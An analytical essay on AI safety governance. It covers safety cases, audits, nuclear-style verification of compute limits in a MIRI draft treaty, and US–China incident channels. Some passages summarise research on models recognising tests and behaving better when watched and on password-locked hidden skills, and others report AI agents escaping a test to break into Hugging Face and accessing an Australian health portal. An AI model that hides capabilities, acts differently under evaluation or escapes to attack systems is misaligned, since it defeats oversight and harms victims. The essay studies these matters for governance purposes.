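Miotti suggests that companies could show how a system reaches its conclusions, and demonstrate that it cannot autonomously deceive people and that defeating its restrictions would cost more than, say, $100,000. He concedes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this way. He looks to nuclear power for a better method, but misreads the NRC's cancer goal as a 0.1 percent limit on the chance that a reactor adds any risk to its neighbors. The goal actually limits the added cancer risk to 0.1 percent of their existing cancer risk.

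Capability tests are the most developed form of evidence, but Scholefield and colleagues list several reasons to distrust them. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's score. Nobody can list every dangerous capability or foresee every way someone might use one. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

The tests are also becoming too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR could therefore set a lower limit on the model's ability, but not the upper limit that a safety case based on inability needs.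 Even an accurate figure would not be enough, because a model that fails half the time may still succeed if someone runs a thousand copies.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to create, and timing people on them is slow. A task that takes a skilled person a month costs a month's salary for each person who attempts it, and testers need many such tasks. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, as some estimates from 2026 suggest, a test suite with room for three doublings would be useful for about a year.

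Models that recognize tests are a more serious problem, because a system that behaves well only when tested could pass any number of tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models both test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Anthropic reported the same year that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that belief, it misbehaved somewhat more often. These results show that a model's good behavior in a test can depend partly on noticing the test. They do not show that a model was concealing a plan, and the models involved are now old.

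Testers can sometimes uncover a hidden skill by retraining the model. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the user supplied a password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough to make the models use the skill without the password. This is a reason to let public testers retrain a model, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty might. However, the researchers had planted the hidden skills, and the models were not trying to resist retraining. Testers would also need to know which skill to look for.

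Developers can probably already produce something like the NRC's "reasonable assurance" for models that clearly lack the ability to escape. For models that may have that ability, they cannot come close to showing that the annual extinction risk is below 5 in 10 million, the upper bound suggested by nuclear safety goals. A government that applied such a limit strictly and put the burden of proof on developers would in practice be banning those models until the science improved. Governments unwilling to do this will have to accept weaker evidence and tell the public so.

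### Audit duties in 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses loosely for AI in general. According to news reports, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor may find a problem that executives had missed or ignored, but the accord does not require prior approval, so the company still decides whether to release a model.

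Illinois law requires the AI developers it covers to undergo audits. Unlike a license, which holds up a project until the regulator is satisfied, an audit may report on a model that people are already using. State laws are also politically vulnerable. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also promise to send the Commission a safety report around the time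 of release and, in many cases, to use independent testers.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or through outside experts, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, and the Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before it can require measures to reduce it, so part of the burden of proof stays with the regulator. The act also excludes military systems, and its duties for general-purpose models depend largely on the developer placing the model on the European market. A company could lose control of a model before placing it on that market. If the company had published the weights, an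 order to withdraw the model would not remove copies that other people had already downloaded.

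## Checking that states and companies comply

A country's own licenses give other governments little assurance if that country is running a forbidden project itself. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the late 1950s, and many proposals for checking an AI agreement start from their methods.

### Nuclear safeguards step by step

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons are not turning nuclear material into bombs. Under its *safeguards*, each of these states declares its nuclear material and facilities. It also gives the agency the design of each facility, so inspectors know where material enters and leaves, and where someone might remove it unnoticed.

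The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 350 and counts 446 at the end. According to its records, it should have 450, so 4 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors have to find out whether the gap is a measurement error or half the plutonium needed for a bomb.

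Large plants make this much harder. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it to within 1 percent, its count could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. In 2003 Japan reported that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai plant, a figure it later revised to 59 kilograms.

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. If the seal on a storage cask is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. During visits, inspectors compare the records with the material, take measurements and check the equipment. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated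 plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn either into a bomb quickly. For the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, it aims to detect a diversion within about a year.

If the accounts do not add up or a state refuses access, the inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Referral can also be slow. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 2006.

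### What Iraq's hidden program showed

Iraq passed these checks for years. Inspectors visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a secret uranium enrichment program that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings inspectors had no routine right to enter.

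Iraq had also planned to cheat with material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and build a bomb before the IAEA could respond. The war interrupted the work. Iraq admitted to the project only in 1995, after the former head of its weapons programs defected.

Accounting had shown that what Iraq declared was correct, but not that Iraq had declared everything. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it also declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and trade in specialized equipment. Inspectors can enter other buildings on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can interview operators and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium,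 which are hard to remove. In 2003 swabs from a workshop in Tehran revealed enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Iran signed in 2003 and never ratified it.

Safeguards have also never had to control the most powerful states. An AI agreement would have to start with the United States and China, but as recognized nuclear powers, they accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The closer precedent is START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. It allowed short-notice inspections and let each side station inspectors around the clock outside certain missile plants. Its successor worked until Russia halted inspections in August 2022. Six months later, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support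 for Ukraine. Rivals have therefore accepted intrusive inspections, but an unrelated dispute can end them.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its staff inspect declared chemical plants and watch states destroy their weapons. States declared 97 former production facilities, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

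The convention also lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused state may not refuse. Inspectors can arrive 12 hours after giving notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can cancel the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site, and may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. Apparently no member has requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a state determined to cheat.

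Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW inspections confirmed the violation but did not end it, and members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and relies on annual reports that members are supposed to submit about their own laboratories. A support unit of three people handles the paperwork. Experts began studying possible inspection measures in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting draft protocol in 2001. American officials worried that inspectors would learn companies' secrets. They also argued that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". States could raise both objections to inspections of data centers.

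The Soviet Union violated the convention on a huge scale, although it was one of the treaty's three official custodians. Its Biopreparat program ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. The program produced anthrax and smallpox in large quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large it was from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

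Wasil and colleagues conclude from five case studies that an AI agreement will need strong verification. The contrast between chemical and biological weapons supports this conclusion, but it does not prove that inspections explain the different outcomes. Governments may have accepted inspections for chemical weapons because factories are easier to inspect than laboratories and because they wanted the weapons less. Data centers, like factories, are easier to inspect than research on algorithms, which is more like laboratory work.

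### A draft agreement for AI

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that applies most of these methods to AI. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving AI control problems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it, and suggest building up to it in stages.

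The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids the disputes over a laboratory's intentions that can arise under biological weapons law, where the legality of the work depends on its purpose.

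#### Compute limits

The paper calls its figures best guesses that need further study. It measures chip clusters in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one H100.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model, including any that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
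| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training | Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The upper limit is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. The draft could not recall the ones with public weights, but it would limit how much anyone could retrain them.

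A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the training. A French company would therefore need permission from two foreign governments to train a model with a hundredth of the maximum compute. The Technical Body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

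#### Registering and locating chips

Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction.

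Sites would have to be accessible to inspectors, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport. States could not spread chips across too many locations to monitor. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

#### Monitoring chip production

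A register of existing chips would soon be out of date unless new chips were added immediately. Under the draft, monitors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging, testing and sale until it reached a declared facility. Factories that the coalition could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production to keep a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

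Monitoring AI chip production is probably one of the easier parts of an agreement to carry out, because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. But China is developing its own supply chain, and the agreement would also need an arrangement with Taiwan, which China does not recognize as a state. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

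#### Inspections

The coalition would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Operators can legitimately use declared chips for *inference* (running a finished model), but the same chips can also train a new one. The draft lists cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work as ways to check. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that let a data center run chatbots but made large training runs impractical. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

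The authors would like chips to report their own use securely, but they think the necessary hardware needs another two to five years of development. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) warns that an inspector sent to count chips might learn other secrets, and judges that monitoring workloads across borders with the techniques of the time would be "likely unacceptably intrusive". The draft covers military data centers but allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners there, although a government would be most likely to hide a project in such places.

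For undeclared sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and other states could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This makes the rule weakest against the two states most able to build a dangerous system. Under the chemical treaty, an accused state would need the votes of three-quarters of the council to block an inspection. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving both countries all the Technical Body's information and protecting their right to use satellites and other intelligence, and a refusal would look suspicious.

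If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require a state to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend measures including sabotage and military strikes.

#### Research restrictions

The draft would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

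American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. These numbers look manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and prohibited research may require little more than an ordinary computer. The authors expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but not necessarily a handful of people working on a new approach.

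Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. That information was specialized and had few civilian uses, whereas universities around the world already teach the methods behind today's AI. A research ban would also intrude on scientists' ordinary work much more than a register of chips would, and officials could abuse it to silence people. The authors reply that leaving superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would be a greater danger to freedom. How convincing that is depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is, and governments disagree about that.

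#### Whistleblowers

The draft would protect anyone who in good faith reported a hidden data center, a banned training run or a false declaration. It would also protect their relatives, cancel nondisclosure agreements that prevented such reports, and require states to offer asylum. Nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection for informants. These rules might be especially useful inside companies, because their engineers would know about a secret training run long before an inspector did.

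Defectors exposed Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, which no inspector had looked for. But the program had existed for 16 years before Pasechnik defected, and nearly all of its 50,000 employees had kept quiet or had no safe way to speak. A secret AI project could be far smaller and finish in months, so it might be complete before anyone reported it.

### How much a hidden cluster could do

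An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so at 40 percent use the figure is about 4 × 10¹⁴, the speed assumed in the earlier examples. The length of a training run is the compute required, divided by the number of chips times their speed. For 1,000 chips and the draft's upper limit, that is

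10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Sixteen chips, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, would need about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate that it would take two years, because they assume 50 percent use and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.

The limit would weaken over time even if nobody changed it. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, the same capability will take 27 times less compute after three years.

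| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 day |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 5 hours |

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 1,000 H100s would cost $31 million, which almost any government could afford. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,000 American homes. According to the draft, intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but it is uncertain whether they could find one with 1,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier paper that Scher co-wrote, judges that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 if it already had the chips. The state could also link several such clusters for a single training run. A state could therefore break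 the limit every week at a site that satellites might well miss.

The coalition would therefore depend heavily on the register. If a country owned a million AI chips and hid 5,000, its declaration would be 99.5 percent complete but still omit a serious violation. Iraq's declaration had the same flaw on a larger scale. Governments did not keep a register when companies sold today's chips, so investigators would have to reconstruct the total from sales records, customs data and interviews.

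A single violation might do little harm at first, because 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the compute used for the most advanced models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked American executive order, would take 5,000 hidden chips about 19 months, which gives investigators time to look for them. But after three years of efficiency gains, the same chips could match that run in about three weeks.

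To keep its original strength for three years, the draft would have to cut its upper limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² FLOP and the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to 0.6 of one. If the limits stayed the same, then in a little over four years, training a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit today would take less than 10²² FLOP and so need no approval. The Technical Body's director could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the Executive Council agreed. Repeated cuts would eventually bring home computers under monitoring, which the draft is meant to avoid.

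This is why they want to restrict research. The threefold gain is an average from a period of open and well-funded work, and a ban would presumably slow progress. But progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a sevenfold gain on its own. A compute limit without a research ban would probably work for a few years. Adding a ban might make it last longer, but no one has tried to enforce such a ban on a field this large.

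### AI chips and fissile material

*Fissile material*, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, because the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It also summarizes critics' objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that software is much harder to monitor than physical material.

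The scarcity of advanced chips makes compliance easier to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training with uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce. Hardly any country can make the most advanced chips, fewer than can enrich uranium. Chips also become outdated within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for decades. But a bomb consumes its fissile material, whereas the same chips can train one model after another. Chip scarcity also may not last, since export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

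Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and enrichment leaves traces like those that exposed the workshop in Tehran. Chips leave no such traces, and a hidden AI cluster looks much like any other room of computers. Nuclear material is not easy to find either, though. Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret, and outsiders learned of it from exiles and intelligence agencies. Chips are also easier to count. Measurements at a plutonium plant always have some error, but 1,000 chips with serial numbers should still be 1,000 chips at the next inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists this among the reasons to focus on chips. Counting works only for chips that have been recorded, so it would help most with new production.

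Civilian demand for AI chips is a serious problem for the comparison with nuclear inspections. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to around 3 to 5 percent, and a state has to enrich it much further to make a bomb. Civilian users need very little bomb-grade material, so inspectors can treat a large amount of it as suspicious. But a chip that runs an existing model for customers can be used in a banned training run after only a change of software. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor ordinary business computing all the time, at far more sites than the 700 or so nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. Supporters of the draft can answer that most customers would hardly notice, because existing models would keep running, although companies that wanted to train new models would.

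**Copying** has no close nuclear parallel. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them indefinitely, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. A stolen bomb design is of limited use without fissile material. A Pakistani-led smuggling network supplied Libya with a bomb design, but Libya never built a weapon. Stolen weights can be used without repeating the training that produced them. Controls on chips therefore work best before a dangerous model exists. Once someone has published the weights, inspectors would have to control what people run, which is far more intrusive. Scher and colleagues accept this and give it as a reason to stop development early. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up work toward superintelligence just by running. That assumption looks weaker now that companies use AI for much of their own research.

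Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that chip controls would work. Her review covers only works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain, so it cannot show how many experts reject the comparison altogether. Among those works, she highlights a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker that counters the skeptics. It argues that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than the nuclear checks that have succeeded, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

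Governments could test Baker's claim before agreeing on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify a treaty restricting nuclear tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests similar pilot studies for AI. The United States and China could each declare one data center, let the other side try to work out what its chips were doing, and see how much confidential information leaked.

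## Warning other states of serious incidents

Accidents can happen even in countries that comply fully with an AI agreement. If an AI system escaped in one country and broke into computers in another, the second government would need to know within hours to protect its networks and avoid mistaking the accident for an attack. Governments already have arrangements for warning one another about accidents with nuclear weapons and reactors. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work.

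### Nuclear hotlines and accident notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Moscow and Washington, the *hotline*, "for use in time of emergency". The agreement does not define an emergency or prescribe what a message must contain, but it requires each government to deliver incoming messages to its leader promptly. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were going to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

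An agreement of September 1971 removed part of this discretion. Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless. The duty to notify also applies when a missile warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference. The agreement names the hotline as the main route for urgent messages but does not list what they must contain. Its wording suits AI because a government does not have to know what happened before it sends a message. Either side may ask the other for information about an unexplained incident.

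Neither arrangement covered power reactors. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday, April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on Monday evening, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The government responsible for the facility must then notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The government must then share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures, and keep that information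 up to date. Each country also names a contact point available around the clock.

The country that had the accident decides whether the convention applies, which is a serious weakness. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels outside Russia were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not require it to notify other states.

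Since 1990 governments have also used the International Nuclear Event Scale. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. A national official rates the event and sends the IAEA a form that describes it and explains the rating. Governments report events voluntarily, normally those at level 2 or above, and aim to do so within 24 hours.

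The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale would be a poor trigger for an urgent warning, because severity takes time to establish. Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on March 12, 2011, raised it to 5 six days later, and raised it to 7 only on April 12. The scale can also rate near misses, according to how many layers of protection failed. A fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain in 1989 released no radiation but was still rated at level 3. AI incidents to date have been closer to near misses than to major disasters, so a scale for AI would need to rate near misses from the start.

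### The US–China steps of September to November 2026

The United States and China announced in May 2026 that they would hold a dialogue on AI safety but gave few details, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* by Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Kimmel writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed over unrelated issues. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

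President Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. (This is the administration's looser use of the term, for AI in general.) The two countries also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), contains the same two commitments but refers to AI. Asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

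Both sides have therefore publicly committed to a channel. However, it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Officials have offered some hints, though none of them appear in the published text about the channel. Earlier talks concerned incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said that future talks could cover the response to uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global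 governance*.

The Chinese and US militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026). A dangerous AI incident could begin in a company and look like a military cyberattack, so the people who answer the two lines would need to talk to each other.

Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. That is closer to the Early Notification Convention than to the 1963 hotline, which leaders could use for anything. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though this was an American official's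 expectation and not an agreed text.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Here the leader of one of the two main AI powers endorses the central aim of existential safety, but the account presents this as Xi's position, not a joint commitment. The account does not mention the incident channel, a session of the dialogue or military decisions.

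The military understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. These rules differ, since a drone that chose its own target would break the first but probably not the second. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

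An earlier understanding was narrower but firmer. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). Diplomats can quote that statement to either government, whereas the United States would have no text to cite if China disputed Bessent's account.

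By early December, neither government appeared to have published rules for the channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### How a warning travels

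Suppose an American developer's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese company. The developer has to notice the incident, work out that its own agents are responsible and tell an American authority. Officials there have to decide that the incident is serious enough to warrant a warning and send one to their Chinese counterparts, who must pass it to the people who can protect Chinese networks. The warning will be late if any step is slow.

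In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the delay came at the start, because OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after the attack became public. Outsiders raised the alarm first, as they did with the fallout over Sweden.

If the victim had been a Chinese state bank, investigators in Beijing might have traced the traffic to American servers and found a skilled attacker with no obvious criminal motive. They would probably have suspected the American government. Washington could truthfully have denied involvement but could not have explained what had happened. A duty to report known incidents would not have helped during those days, because the developer did not yet know about this one. A right to ask questions, like the one in the 1971 agreement, might have helped, because American officials could have passed the question to the leading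 developers and told them to check their logs, provided the officials had the power to demand an answer.

An AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 18, 2026, and the company reported it to the government on September 10, 84 days later. That delay was about 30 times as long as the Soviet silence after Chernobyl, although the incident was far less dangerous. An agent that could copy itself would have had 12 weeks to spread before the government knew to look for it. A delay like this can combine slow discovery, which better monitoring shortens, with a slow decision to report, which a legal deadline shortens.

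Warnings can also fail after a developer has done what it should. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike. A government may also refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and China declined. Staffing the AI channel around the clock with technical officials would reduce both problems, since they could take routine messages without a political decision to answer.

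### What companies have to report

The channel can carry only what the two governments know. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that American and Chinese companies do not currently provide the information the channel would need. Lee studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Hedlin is an AI policy researcher.

In the United States, they write, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to tell a regulator or set a deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for the government to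 receive reports of breaches and other AI incidents. It is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

The government also has little capacity to check what a company tells it. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Commerce Department's AI testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

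China's government has broad authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently required safety testing and protection against loss of control. But several ministries share oversight, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs. A Chinese company might therefore report an incident to officials who could not judge how serious it was.

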